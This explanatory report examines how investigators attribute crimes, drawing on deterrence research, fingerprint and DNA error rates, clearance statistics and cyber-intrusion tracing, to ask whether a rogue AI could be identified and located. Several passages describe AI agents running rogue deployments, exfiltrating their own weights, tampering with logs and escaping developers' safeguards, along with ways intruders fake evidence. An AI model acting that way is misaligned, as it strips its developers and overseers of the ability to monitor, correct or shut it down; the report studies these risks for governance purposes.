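# Physical evidence, attribution and the problem of identifying and locating a rogue AI

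## What must investigators establish before they can punish a crime?

Attribution means establishing who or what carried out an act, to a stated level of confidence. Police attribute burglaries to burglars from fingerprints, DNA and witnesses. Security analysts attribute computer intrusions to hackers, criminal groups and governments from logs, malicious code and intelligence reports. More recently, investigators have had to trace intrusions to AI agents, which are AI models connected to tools so that they can act over many steps. The hardest case is a rogue AI, a system acting outside the control of both its developer (the organisation that trained it) and its operator (whoever is running it). Police cannot identify such a system by fingerprints or a face, and some legal scholars and security analysts doubt that ordinary enforcement could do much about it.

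### From the act to the conviction

Before a crime can be punished, somebody has to notice it. Investigators then have to identify the actor, or establish who or what it is, and locate it, or find where they can physically reach it. They have to hold it, and prosecutors have to prove the case. Any of these steps can fail while the others succeed. A bank may notice a theft and never learn who did it. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), a paper on agent identity in China, points out that one can watch an anonymous actor in perfect detail "and still have no defendant". Even when a government knows a hacker's name and home town, it may have no means of making an arrest there.

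The criminologist Daniel Nagin treats the certainty of punishment as a product of conditional probabilities. In Nagin's *Deterrence*, a review of the research, these are the chance of apprehension given a crime, of prosecution given apprehension, of conviction given prosecution, and of a sanction given conviction. Splitting apprehension into its parts, and folding the court stages into one, gives:

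P(punished) = P(noticed) × P(identified | noticed) × P(located | identified) × P(held | located) × P(proved | held)

The upright bar means "given that". If the five probabilities for some crime were 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8 (numbers invented for illustration), their product would be about 0.47, so roughly half of such offences would end in punishment. If a perfect disguise then cut the chance of identification from 0.8 to 0.05 and nothing else changed, the product would fall to about 0.029. Better prosecutors would hardly help, since raising the chance of proof from 0.8 to 1 would lift the product only to about 0.036. Even if every other step were certain, the product could not exceed 0.05, because a product of probabilities is never larger than its smallest factor.

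Repeated offending makes punishment more likely. If the disguised offender strikes 20 times, and each offence carries an independent 2.9% chance of punishment, the chance of at least one punishment is about 45%. If the offender commits a single very damaging act, investigators have only one chance.

The steps also don't have to happen in the order the formula gives. When police catch a burglar inside the house, they have located and detained the offender before they know the person's name. They can do this because the offender has a body, and holding the body means holding the offender. Whether anything similar exists for software is one of the harder questions about rogue AI.

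### Traces, and how far they narrow the field

Physical investigation rests on an idea from the French forensic pioneer Edmond Locard, who wrote in 1920 that nobody can act with the intensity a crime requires without leaving marks. Students and colleagues later shortened this to "every contact leaves a trace", now called Locard's exchange principle. A burglar leaves fibres and skin cells on a window frame and carries away splinters of glass. According to Forensic Science Simplified's *Principles of Trace Evidence*, investigators use such material to link people and objects to places, often as a starting lead for an inquiry.

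Investigators may miss a trace, rain may wash it away, or an officer may contaminate it, so Locard's principle guarantees less than its slogan suggests. The Sydney Declaration, a recent statement of forensic principles by the International Association of Forensic Sciences, keeps Locard's central idea without the guarantee. According to the text reproduced in *Science serving justice*, activity and presence produce traces, traces are "the remnants of past activities", and forensic science deals with "a continuum of uncertainties". This definition of a trace covers digital remnants as well as bodily ones, since log entries, copied files and payment records are all changes that an act leaves behind and an investigator can read.

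Class evidence narrows the source of a trace to a group. A boot print of a certain make and size might fit, say, 500 people in a town of 50,000. Individual evidence points to a single source. Examiners hope a fingerprint or a full DNA profile will do this, though every such method has an error rate. Several independent pieces of class evidence can together narrow the source almost as far. If the boot print fits one person in 100 and an unrelated fibre also fits one in 100, about five people in the town would fit both.

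Even individual evidence does not name a suspect by itself. In *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, an essay for the Hoover Institution, Lin points out that fingerprints, DNA, a photograph or a distinctive typing rhythm identify nobody unless investigators have a database to compare them with. Without one, they can say only that the same individual committed two or more of the acts. Identifying someone by a fingerprint therefore requires both the print and a stored record to match it to, and only the print depends on having a body.

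### Why the chance of capture matters more than the sentence

The chain also helps prevent crimes, because people offend less when they expect the police to catch them. In the economist Gary Becker's classic model, a rational actor obeys a rule when the expected penalty exceeds the expected gain from breaking it. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) applies this model to AI behaviour as a hypothesis. If the expected penalty is the chance of punishment multiplied by its size, doubling the sentence should deter as much as doubling the chance of punishment.

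Real offenders respond more to the likelihood of being caught than to the severity of punishment. The US National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), which summarizes a 2013 review by Nagin, calls the certainty of capture "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment". A later review of how people perceive risk, from NSI (2024), also ranks likelihood first, then speed of punishment, then severity.

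Some of the best evidence comes from sudden changes in policing. In September 1944 German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force, and street crimes such as robbery rose sharply, while crimes like fraud were less affected. Nagin also reviews a randomised experiment in which roughly doubling police patrols at high-crime spots cut crime calls by 6% to 13%. The evidence that longer sentences reduce crime is weaker. In Florida, where punishment becomes much harsher at 18, researchers found no statistically significant drop in offending at that age. California's "three strikes" law lowered arrest rates by about 20% among people who faced a third-strike sentence, compared with a similar group who did not. But the third strike carried 25 years or more in prison, and the researchers judged that this probably cost far more than the avoided crimes were worth.

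Nagin points out that the research behind the certainty finding is almost exclusively about the chance of apprehension, and covers little of the later stages in court. In Nagin's view, most of the deterrence comes from police acting as "sentinels", whose visible presence stops a crime from happening. Much less comes from police acting as "apprehension agents", who arrest people afterwards, and better detective work probably does not raise the risk of apprehension by much. The finding therefore strongly supports using guards and patrols, but only weakly supports the idea that fingerprints and DNA reduce crime by deterring offenders. They may still reduce it by helping police remove offenders from the street, an effect that criminologists call incapacitation and that also acts on the offender's body.

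### Three answers to "who did it?" in computing

Computer intrusions complicate an investigation because the intruder and the target can be on different continents. Lin writes that attribution can mean identifying the machine, the human intruder who set it in motion, or the party ultimately responsible. In Lin's invented example, an intruder in Greece called George breaks into a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco through the home computer of Karen, an 84-year-old in Arkansas. George is a Chinese citizen who belongs to a Russian crime group, whose head is a close friend of a senior Russian intelligence officer.

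Investigators start with the San Francisco computer, which holds the network address of the computer that contacted it. With a subpoena, they can ask the internet provider which subscriber was using that address. The provider may have deleted the records, or may share one address among many customers. If the provider can identify the subscriber, it will name Karen, who has done nothing wrong. Malicious code on her computer may then lead investigators to an address in Greece.

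Investigators need other evidence to name the person, since anyone could have been sitting at that keyboard or have stolen George's password. Lin compares this to a road death, where knowing whose car hit the pedestrian does not establish who was driving. A question George posted in a private hackers' forum eight days before the attack might help, as might a picture from the computer's camera.

The responsible party could plausibly be George alone, the crime group, Greece, China or Russia. Investigators cannot determine which from technical evidence, and Lin treats the choice as partly a legal and political judgement. They can therefore complete one level of attribution and still know almost nothing about the next.

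### What the levels become for an AI

When an AI is involved, investigators must identify five things rather than follow a simple sequence from machine to person to organisation. A trained model is a file of numbers, called its weights, that can run in many places at once. Each running copy is a separate instance.

| What investigators name | Nearest equivalent in an ordinary intrusion | What the answer allows |
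|---|---|---|
| Hardware: the chips doing the computing | The machine | Seizing it or switching it off |
| Instance: the running copy that acted | The person at the keyboard | Halting that copy and reading its records |
| Model: the weights behind the instance | None that is close | Narrowing the source to all copies of those weights |
| Operator: whoever is running the instance | The intruder, or the organisation behind the intruder | Warning, ordering or prosecuting someone |
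| Developer: whoever trained the model | The author of a hacking tool | Getting technical help and, where the developer hosts the model, logs |

At the model level, even a perfect match between an intruder's behaviour and a particular model would be only class evidence if a thousand instances were running the same weights, because any of them could be the intruder. Identical twins pose the same problem for DNA evidence, on a much smaller scale.

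*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) formally defines the problem as determining, from something an AI agent did, which operator deployed it. The method covers agents that send their queries to a model on a vendor's servers. The vendor can search its logs for the session, which roughly corresponds to the instance, and for the account, which leads towards the operator. The vendor may not be the model's developer, since hosting companies also serve models that others trained.

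Chocron and colleagues argue that agents are not "inherently more anonymous than humans". Agents use the same networks and accounts as people, and produce much of the same metadata. The difficulty, they argue, is that the evidence is split between the victim, who sees the harmful actions but not the account behind them, and the vendor, who has the account but cannot see what the agent did in the outside world. They cite the 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which was attributed only after the victim's investigation and OpenAI's were connected. Human attackers benefit from similar splits, so this part of the problem has more to do with cooperation and record-keeping than with agents' lack of a body.

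### Two kinds of rogue AI

How much of this evidence exists depends on whose computers the AI is using. A rogue agent on its developer's machines leaves traces in the developer's own systems, and the developer can switch it off. The evaluation group METR uses the term "rogue deployment" for a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust against security measures. METR expected that robustness to increase substantially within months. The developer of such an agent would know who built it, but may not notice that it has gone rogue if nobody is watching the right logs or if the agent can tamper with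 them.

A self-hosted rogue AI runs on hardware that its developer neither owns nor rents, and so cannot switch off. The AI might copy its own weights out of the company, or a human might steal them. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) singles out this kind of theft because a copy outside the company runs without any of the developer's safeguards. Nobody needs to steal an open-weight model, one whose weights are public, since anyone with enough hardware can run it unobserved. In either case, no vendor log records what the instance is thinking or doing, and Chocron and colleagues place such agents outside the scope of their method.

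*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a study of how outsiders might detect AI beyond human control, finds that the visible evidence shrinks as an agent moves from cloud services to fully local machines. But the study adds that an agent cannot fully escape its need for physical resources, since it has to run on chips somewhere and someone supplies the electricity.

An agent can also fall between the two kinds. Its controlling software may run on a stranger's computer while every step of its reasoning still goes through a commercial model service. The vendor of that service still logs the agent's requests and can cut it off by closing the account.

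### The argument that enforcement would fail

An early version of the pessimistic case comes from the lawyer Jonathan Schnader. Schnader (2019), in *Mal-Who?*, imagines a decentralised AI spread over thousands of computers, acting with no human direction. Investigators who traced its code to one computer would learn little by examining or destroying it, and no state could capture the program and bring it to court. In general form the argument runs:

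1. Enforcement works largely because offenders have bodies, which leave traces and which police can find and hold.
2. Digital actors leave no bodily traces.
3. A rogue AI is a digital actor with no person behind it.
4. So enforcement would largely fail against a rogue AI.

The conclusion follows only if nothing else can help investigators identify and locate an offender as bodies do, and payment records, network logs and the hardware itself all might. If physical evidence solves only a modest share of ordinary crimes, losing it would also make only a modest difference. The removal of Denmark's police in 1944 mattered a great deal for robbery but less for fraud, where offender and victim need not meet, which suggests that the difference varies by offence.

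Software leaves no bodily traces, almost by definition, and *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) describes AI agents as "incorporeal beings without bodies". Human hackers are more likely to leave such traces, because they type at keyboards and live at physical addresses. Investigators who catch them have often followed the digital trail back to the person, but a rogue AI's trail may not lead to anyone.

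"No person behind it" can mean several things. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes an owner who dies while the agent keeps running, and owners who hide behind shell companies. There is nobody to find in the first case, but the hidden owners exist and are only hard to find. Even an AI that nobody directs has a developer, and it usually runs on equipment that belongs to someone, who may not know it is there.

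The purpose of enforcement also matters. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) doubts that fines or prison could deter agents, since by default they do not explicitly value money or freedom. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) doubts that threats of retaliation would move a powerful AI that had escaped control. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues instead that competent agents will respond to liability or asset seizure if they learn of these consequences and the consequences affect their goals. *Deviant Machines* (2026), a criminological study, found nothing in the AI incidents it studied that corresponds to an offender anticipating a sanction. That counts against relying on deterrence for now, though an agent that has never faced a credible sanction has had little reason to anticipate one.

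Stopping a rogue AI may require investigators to establish less than deterring it would. Schnader proposes that any state could destroy an unregistered AI that nobody can attribute, using cyber operations rather than attacks on another country's computers. The state would not need a defendant or a trial, but it would still have to notice the program, recognise it and find the machines it runs on.

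## How much do fingerprints, DNA and physical presence help to catch offenders?

The argument that enforcement would fail against a rogue AI starts from the premise that police catch offenders largely because offenders have bodies. Laboratories can link a fingerprint or a bloodstain to a person with high accuracy, but police collect such evidence at only a minority of crime scenes. They solve most cases because somebody saw the offender, already knew them or caught them in the act. These cases also depend on offenders having bodies, but mostly not on the physical traces they leave.

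### How examiners compare fingerprints

Fingertips have raised ridges that end, split and join in intricate patterns. A finger that touches a window may leave a partial, smudged copy of its pattern, called a latent print. An examiner compares the latent print with an exemplar, a clean print from a known person.

The most common method of fingerprint examination is ACE-V, which stands for analysis, comparison, evaluation and verification. The examiner first analyses the latent print to decide whether it holds enough detail to use. The examiner then compares its ridge features side by side with those of another print and judges whether the two came from the same source or different sources, or whether the result is inconclusive. A second examiner verifies the result, although US guidelines have required this only for identifications. Examiners rely on expert judgement rather than a fixed numerical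 threshold.

If police already have a suspect, the examiner compares the latent print with that person's exemplar. If they don't, software searches a database for the most similar prints, and the examiner compares each one with the latent print. The second task is harder because an innocent suspect's prints will probably look quite different from the latent print, whereas the software selects candidates from millions of prints because they resemble it.

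### How often examiners are wrong

*Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2011) reported the first large test of fingerprint examiners' accuracy. It was a "black box" study, which the National Institute of Justice describes as one that measures the accuracy of conclusions without considering how examiners reached them. Each of 169 practising examiners compared about 100 pairs of prints. The researchers knew which pairs matched, and took the non-matching pairs from difficult database searches.

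In a test of fingerprint examiners, participants wrongly declared a match in 6 of 4,083 comparisons of prints from different people, a false positive rate of 0.1%. They wrongly ruled out the true source in 7.5% of comparisons of prints from the same person, and 85% of examiners made this mistake at least once. No two examiners made the same false positive error, so an independent second check would probably have caught all six. Most participants had volunteered and all knew they were being tested, which may have made them more careful than usual. Casework also includes checks that the test left out.

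The FBI's searchable collection grew from 580 million fingers to 1.28 billion, according to the instructions for Noblis' *Latent Print Black Box Study 2022* (2022). A bigger collection contains closer look-alikes, so researchers worried that false matches would rise. *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions* (Hicklin, Richetelli et al., 2025) found no sign of such a rise among 156 examiners. On pairs from different people, 0.2% of responses were false identifications, and a single examiner made most of them. On pairs from the same finger, 62.6% of responses were correct identifications and 4.2% were wrong exclusions. In the rest of the same-finger responses, examiners judged the comparison inconclusive or the latent print unusable.

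A likelihood ratio expresses how much such a match is worth as evidence:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence | the suspect is the source) ÷ P(evidence | someone else is the source)

The likelihood ratio for a match declared by an average examiner in the 2025 study is 0.626 ÷ 0.002, or about 313. Investigators multiply it by the odds they would have given before seeing the evidence. If a witness's account has already made the odds even that the suspect left the print, a declared match raises them to 313 to 1, and probably higher, since an innocent suspect's fingerprints are unlikely to closely resemble the print. Suppose instead that the suspect comes from a list of 20 database candidates, with a 50% chance that the true source is on the list. Each candidate then starts with a 1 in 40 chance of being the source, and a declared match raises it to about 89%. Roughly one in nine of these database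 matches would be wrong if nobody checked them, even though the examiner's work is equally good in both cases.

Database searches also miss people. CSAFE (2025), a US research centre for forensic statistics, reports a test in which examiners made no false identifications but found no match for 41% of the prints, although the true source was in the database. When the software returned the right candidate, examiners missed only two matches. Most of the misses involved poor-quality prints.

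### The scientific critiques and the replies

In its 2009 report, *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States*, a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences concluded that only nuclear DNA analysis had been studied enough to show that it could consistently link evidence to one person with high certainty. The committee called it scientifically implausible that fingerprint comparison had an error rate of zero, as some examiners had told courts for decades. It also thought that ACE-V, the method fingerprint examiners use, was too loosely specified to ensure that two examiners would reach the same result, and that it did too little to protect against bias.

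In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) applied a stricter test, requiring black-box studies to establish the error rate of any method that relies on an examiner's judgement. Fingerprint comparison passed, largely because of the 2011 study. But PCAST warned that the false positive rate was probably higher than jurors expected, and could be as high as 1 in 306 on the 2011 data or 1 in 18 on another crime laboratory's data. The 1 in 306 is higher than the 0.1% that Ulery and colleagues reported because PCAST excluded inconclusive answers and took the upper end of the margin of error. PCAST also accepted DNA analysis of samples from one person and of simple mixtures, but not analysts' subjective readings of complex mixtures. It rejected bite-mark comparison.

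The FBI and the Justice Department disputed much of the report, objecting that PCAST had devised its own criteria for validity and discounted other kinds of research. Practitioners also argue that a test's average error rate cannot give the chance of error in a particular case, because laboratories add a second examiner and other safeguards.

A second examiner helps only if that person works independently. After the Madrid train bombings of 2004, the FBI matched a print to Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer who had no part in the attack. Other FBI examiners, who knew the first examiner's conclusion, confirmed the match, and a court-appointed expert agreed. Spanish police then traced the print to another man. The Justice Department has since told its examiners that they may report an identification, but may not claim that the method is infallible or that they have excluded everyone else in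 the world.

### How a DNA profile works

A standard forensic DNA profile is a short list of numbers. Each number counts how many times a short sequence repeats in a row at a certain place in a person's DNA, and these counts vary between people. Everyone inherits one version of each sequence from each parent, so each place gives two numbers. US laboratories use 20 such places for the national database.

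*The DNA field experiment* (Roman, Reid and colleagues, 2009) describes the stages of the laboratory work. Technicians examine the item and, if necessary, test it for human blood. They extract the DNA, measure how much there is, and copy it many times so that even a tiny sample gives a readable result. An instrument then measures the repeated sequences that make up the DNA profile. If the profile qualifies, an administrator uploads it to CODIS, the software that links US local, state and national DNA databases.

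A DNA profile becomes rarer with each place tested, because the frequencies multiply. Suppose one person in 10 has a given pair of numbers at one place, and one in 10 has a given pair at another. If the two are independent, one person in 100 has both. Seven such places would give 1 in 10 million. A full profile is so rare that no unrelated person is likely to share it, but old, damaged or small samples often yield only a partial one. Close relatives share more of the numbers than strangers do.

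A DNA match establishes whose cells were found, but not when or how they got there, and the owner of a house will have left far more DNA there than a burglar did. Technicians in Orange County, California, swabbed many objects that they thought burglars had touched, but only 41% of the profiles went into the DNA database CODIS, because it was often difficult to show that the DNA came from the offender.

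### Why a database search needs more than a match

Ignoring laboratory error, a match to a partial DNA profile shared by 1 person in 10 million has a likelihood ratio of 10 million. If other evidence had given a suspect a 1 in 100 chance of being the source, the match raises the odds to about 100,000 to 1.

Now suppose that police have no suspect and search the same profile against 20 million records:

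expected chance matches = 20,000,000 × 1/10,000,000 = 2

The search will return about two people who have nothing to do with the crime, and there is about an 86% chance that it will return at least one. If the true source is also in the database, the search will return about three names, each with roughly a one in three chance of being right. If the source is not in the database, every name is wrong. Detectives have to rule people out by ordinary means, such as finding that one was in prison at the time. With a fuller profile that matches 1 person in a trillion, the expected number of chance matches falls to 0.00002.

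Police therefore treat a database match as a lead that they must confirm. In three of the four states that Roman and colleagues studied, a match was enough for an arrest warrant, but investigators then had to take a fresh sample from the suspect and test it. In the fourth, Kansas, they needed the fresh sample before they could get a warrant.

### What DNA adds to an investigation

The best measurement of DNA's contribution comes from a US government-funded experiment in five communities between 2005 and 2007. Police collected biological evidence in 2,160 property crimes, mostly burglaries. Researchers randomly chose half of the cases for prompt DNA testing, while detectives investigated the other half in the usual way.

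Investigators identified a suspect in 31% of the cases with DNA testing and about 13% of those without. *The DNA Field Experiment* (Roman, Reid and colleagues, 2008), the original report, gives arrest rates of 16% for tested cases and 8% for the others. The 2009 journal article gives 22% and 10%, but its count of 173 arrests in 1,079 tested cases works out at 16%. On either set of figures, testing roughly doubled the arrest rate. Each additional arrest cost about $14,000.

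Most of the tested cases still went unsolved. Laboratories obtained a DNA profile in 70% of these cases and uploaded a profile to the database in 55%, but only 23% produced a match and 19% led to a suspect. Suspects identified through DNA had an average of 5.6 earlier felony arrests, compared with 1.7 for suspects in the untested cases, probably in part because repeat offenders are more likely to be in the database. Results varied widely between the sites. Denver, which concentrated on blood and followed up matches aggressively, identified suspects through the database in 39% of its tested cases, while Orange County did so in 5%.

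Officers collected fingerprints in only a third of the cases. Where they had both fingerprints and DNA, DNA identified a suspect in 16% of cases and fingerprints in 8%. An earlier British project found fingerprints at six times as many crime scenes as DNA, so fingerprints may still be more useful overall where police routinely search for them.

Every case in the experiment already had biological evidence, but police collect none in most burglaries. Roman and colleagues report that in the United States, a patrol officer under pressure to finish quickly usually interviews the victim, lists the stolen goods, and may or may not look for prints. Without a lead, the investigation effectively ends within about two weeks. Even in England and Wales, where a large government programme paid for more collection, police gathered DNA at 12% of crime scenes in 2004/05, up from 7.3% four years earlier. If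 12% of burglaries yielded DNA, and testing raised the identification rate in those cases by 18 percentage points, as it did in the American experiment, the overall rate would rise by only about two points.

### DNA databases and reoffending

DNA databases can also reduce crime without solving a case, if people who know their profile is on file decide not to offend. This effect is hard to measure because researchers can count only the reoffending that police detect, and a database may cut the number of new crimes while raising the share that lead to a charge.

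Doleac (2012) used the different dates on which American states expanded their DNA databases to compare offenders whose profiles were on file with similar offenders whose profiles were not. In this early version, profiled violent offenders returned to prison more often, which suggested that better detection outweighed deterrence. It also found that larger databases reduced crime rates, especially for offences such as murder and vehicle theft, where police are likely to collect forensic evidence. The version published in 2017 suggested instead that deterrence outweighed detection, because profiling reduced new convictions within five years by 17% among serious violent offenders and by 6% among serious property offenders.

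A Danish reform gave researchers a better way to separate the two effects. In 2005 Denmark began adding people charged with a much wider range of offences to its DNA database, and within months the share of charged people who were added rose from 4% to almost 40%. *The effects of DNA databases on the deterrence and detection of offenders* (Anker, Doleac and Landersø, 2021) compared people charged shortly before and after the change, who were otherwise much alike. Being added to the database cut reoffending in the following year by 6.5 percentage points, or 42%.

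Anker and colleagues isolated deterrence by looking at charges brought within days of an offence. Laboratories need weeks to process a sample, so a database match cannot have led to these charges, and a fall in them must reflect fewer crimes. The researchers estimated that registration in the database made police 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to identify the offender in a new crime, and that each 1% rise in the chance of detection reduced crime by 2.7%.

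This is some of the best evidence that a forensic tool deters people, and it partly counters Nagin's doubt that better detective work raises the risk of capture much. The result applies to people whom police registered because of the reform, in a country with unusually complete records. It also depends on offenders knowing they are on file.

### How many crimes police solve

US police "clear" a crime when they arrest someone for it, or when they have identified and located the offender but cannot make an arrest for a reason beyond their control, such as the offender's death. England and Wales report how many recorded crimes end in a charge or a court summons, which is a stricter test.

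The national totals below come from the FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026). The crime analyst Asher estimated the murder figure from the FBI's monthly data in *Murders in 2025 Were Likely Solved at the Highest Rate This Century*. The 2023 rates come from The Daily Signal, a US news site. The British figures come from the Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2023 to 2024*, except those for firearms, which come from its *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2025 to 2026*.

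| Offence | Place and period | Share solved |
|---|---|---|
| All violent crime | US, 2025 | 47.4% cleared |
| Murder | US, 2025 | About 66.5% cleared |
| All property crime | US, 2025 | 17.4% cleared |
| Assault | US, 2023 | 46% cleared |
| Robbery | US, 2023 | 28% cleared |
| Rape | US, 2023 | 27% cleared |
| Vehicle theft | US, 2023 | 8% cleared |
| Offences involving a firearm | England and Wales, 2025/26 | 12.9% charged |
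| Shoplifting | England and Wales, 2023/24 | 16.4% charged |
| Residential burglary | England and Wales, 2023/24 | 4.3% charged |
| Vehicle theft | England and Wales, 2023/24 | 2.2% charged |

American clearance rates for some offences have probably risen since 2023. Asher's *Summarizing a Historic 2025 Crime Report with Charts & Tables* (2026) puts the 2025 rates for murder, robbery and burglary at their highest in decades. American police still leave more than four in five reported property crimes unsolved, even though every offender presumably had fingerprints and DNA that could identify them.

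### Cases that police solve without a laboratory

Police solve many more assaults than vehicle thefts, and differences in physical evidence do not easily explain the gap. A car thief sits in the car and handles its controls, and may leave plenty of traces. But an assault victim has usually seen the attacker and often knows the attacker's name.

In the FBI's 2025 data, at least 73% of assault victims and 52% of homicide victims knew or were related to the offender, compared with about 25% of robbery victims. British police closed 1.2% of violent offences linked to domestic abuse for lack of a suspect, compared with 20.2% of other violent offences. They closed 73% of residential burglaries and 84% of vehicle thefts for that reason.

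Police can fail to clear a case even when they know the offender's name. At least 78% of the victims of sex offences in the FBI's data knew the offender, yet police cleared only about a quarter of rapes in 2023. In many of those cases the main difficulty is probably proving the crime, because both sides may agree on who was present but disagree about consent.

Anker and colleagues write that police solve most crimes through evidence such as eyewitness accounts, or by catching the offender in the act, before a DNA database could help. A 1975 American study by Greenwood and Petersilia for the RAND Corporation similarly found that the most important factor in whether police solved a case was what the victim told the first patrol officer to arrive. The DNA experiment is consistent with these findings. Ordinary investigation, including fingerprints, identified a suspect in about 12% of cases in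 both groups, and DNA identified additional suspects.

Asher notes that murders with a firearm tend to be harder to solve than other murders. This may be partly because a gunman can kill without touching the victim or getting close, and can leave before anyone gets a good look at him.

### Three advantages of bodies

An offender's body can help investigators in three ways, and an offender who defeats one can still be exposed to the others. One way is by shedding traces, which laboratories depend on and which give police a chance even when nobody was watching. Gloves and a hood remove much of this advantage, and across all burglaries traces seem to add only a few percentage points to the number of suspects.

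A human offender can also be in only one place at a time. Neighbours can see a burglar climbing through a window, and police can arrest the burglar on the spot. Innocent suspects can clear themselves by showing they were elsewhere at the time, and a burglar in custody cannot break into more houses. Much of what witnesses, patrols and prisons do depends on people being in one place, and this probably accounts for more solved crimes than fingerprints and DNA do.

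Finally, people cannot change their bodies much or copy them. A thief can get a new name, phone and car, but keeps the same fingerprints and DNA for life. A record taken after one arrest therefore remains useful after the next crime, and courts can punish the same individual who committed the offence. The deterrent effect of DNA registration in Denmark depends on this permanence, because people who could change their DNA would have little reason to fear being registered.

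Genetic genealogy has recently allowed police to identify people whose DNA is in no police database. Californian investigators had DNA from a series of rapes and murders in the 1970s and 1980s, but it matched no known offender. In 2018 they used a different kind of profile, which records hundreds of thousands of single-letter differences in DNA, and uploaded it to GEDmatch, a website where people look for relatives. The search found distant cousins of the killer. Researchers used family trees to find the ancestors these cousins shared with the killer, then traced those ancestors' descendants to find men of the right age who had lived in the right places. Police collected DNA that one of these men, the former police officer Joseph DeAngelo, had left on his car door and on a discarded tissue. It matched the DNA from the crimes, and in 2020 DeAngelo pleaded guilty to 13 murders.

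DNA can now help identify offenders who are not in a database themselves, if enough of their relatives are. The geneticist Yaniv Erlich and colleagues estimated in 2018 that a search of a database of 1.28 million people would find a third cousin or closer relative for about 60% of Americans of European descent. Investigators still need a good DNA sample and may spend months tracing family trees, and many people object that their relatives' interest in genealogy can expose them to a police search.

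## How are computer intrusions traced to people, and where does the tracing fail?

Investigators trace computer intrusions through the records that computers keep automatically, the software that intruders leave behind, and the intruders' own habits. Intruders can fake most of this evidence, sometimes with almost no effort. Investigators have still identified many of them, often because someone made a careless mistake, trusted an informant or spent the proceeds.

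### From the alert to the intruder's servers

An investigation usually starts with an "indicator of compromise", a technical sign that someone has broken in. *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) describes three kinds. Some are single pieces of data, such as a network address that intruders have used before. Others are computed, such as a hash, a short code calculated from a file that changes if anyone alters the file. Behavioural indicators are combinations of actions that match how a known intruder works, such as sending a certain style of deceptive email to junior staff and then logging in remotely to other computers. Intruders can get a new address or alter a file in minutes, but they need longer to change their working methods.

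Analysts then read the victim's logs to work out how the intruder got in and what happened next. The logs also contain the address of the last machine in the chain, which may belong to an innocent person, like Karen in Lin's example. An intruder can hide behind another machine by renting a private network service for a few dollars a month, or by hijacking a stranger's computer for nothing. Falsifying the logs is harder, because the intruder has to find and change every copy. Rid and Buchanan note that few intruders try, and that those who do give investigators a clue to their skill and their fear of reprisal. Often the victim has not kept the logs at all. A security executive quoted in TechTarget's *The prosecution gap* says that many organisations are not prepared to preserve the evidence a prosecution needs.

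If an intruder logs in with an employee's stolen password, the logs will record the activity under the employee's name. Criminals trade leaked passwords in bulk, so they are easy to get. The employee may have an alibi, such as being in a meeting while the account was active, and investigators can sometimes trace the password back to an earlier theft. In 2011 intruders broke into the security firm RSA and compromised its SecurID login system, which many companies used. A later intrusion at the defence contractor Lockheed Martin reportedly relied on that compromise, so investigators had to connect break-ins at two different companies.

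Analysts can use malicious software, or malware, to link attacks because programmers reuse their work. They concluded that the same programmers wrote Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, and the spying program Duqu, because the two shared important modules that were not publicly available. Finding a common hacking tool in two attacks is much weaker evidence, since thousands of people may have it. Some suppliers also provide the same software to several groups, so the code may identify the supplier rather than the user. The security company Recorded Future points out that analysts can measure what percentage of their bytes two programs share, but need expertise to interpret the result. Anyone who has a sample of a group's malware can easily copy pieces of it, but writing a new program that resembles the group's work throughout takes much more skill.

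Intruders also need servers from which to send instructions to the computers they have broken into, and they can hijack, rent or own these servers. A rented server may leave a registration record and a payment, and one that the intruder owns may lead to a physical address. It is easy to give false registration details, but an intruder who uses many servers and internet domains over several years has to keep every one of them separate from any real identity. In 2014 a researcher at the security company CrowdStrike used registration data to connect the nickname "cpyy" to a man called Chen Ping. Photographs in a folder labelled "office" in Chen's online album showed military hats and the headquarters of a Chinese army unit, which the researcher located in Shanghai.

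### Working hours, language, money and secret intelligence

Intruders often keep regular working hours, which can suggest where they are based. A US indictment of five Chinese army officers in 2014 alleged that they switched off their control system at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends, on a schedule that matched business hours in Shanghai. The build time recorded in a program can provide similar evidence. An intruder can easily change that time, but keeping a whole team on another country's schedule for months is hard. Rid and Buchanan say that such patterns are easy to fake, and that investigators mainly use them to support a theory they already have.

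Language clues can also be faked. When the security company Kaspersky studied a spying program called Careto in 2014, it found Spanish computer settings and slang that a non-native speaker would be unlikely to use. An attacker can change the settings in seconds, and a state could easily hire a fluent speaker to plant convincing slang. Even if genuine, either clue would be class evidence, because hundreds of millions of people speak Spanish.

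Payments can bring investigators closer to an individual. Bitcoin and many other cryptocurrencies record every transfer on a public ledger, so investigators can follow stolen money to an exchange that checks its customers' identities and ask a court to order the exchange to disclose the name. Criminals respond by mixing their money with other people's, moving it between currencies or using exchanges with weak checks. These methods take time and incur fees, and some of the money usually has to reach a person who wants to spend it, though that person may not have carried out the intrusion.

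Intelligence agencies can add evidence from outside the victim's network. In 1998 American officials discovered a long series of thefts, which they called Moonlight Maze, from the Defense Department, NASA and other bodies. Investigators combined the digital traces with intercepted communications, human sources and old aerial photographs, which they used to check whether suspected buildings had recently acquired communications equipment. They attributed the thefts to the Russian government with what Rid and Buchanan call a reasonable level of certainty. An intruder would find such evidence hard to fake without knowing which sources an agency has. But outsiders cannot check it, because publishing it could expose an informant or a listening method.

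### A false flag at the 2018 Winter Olympics

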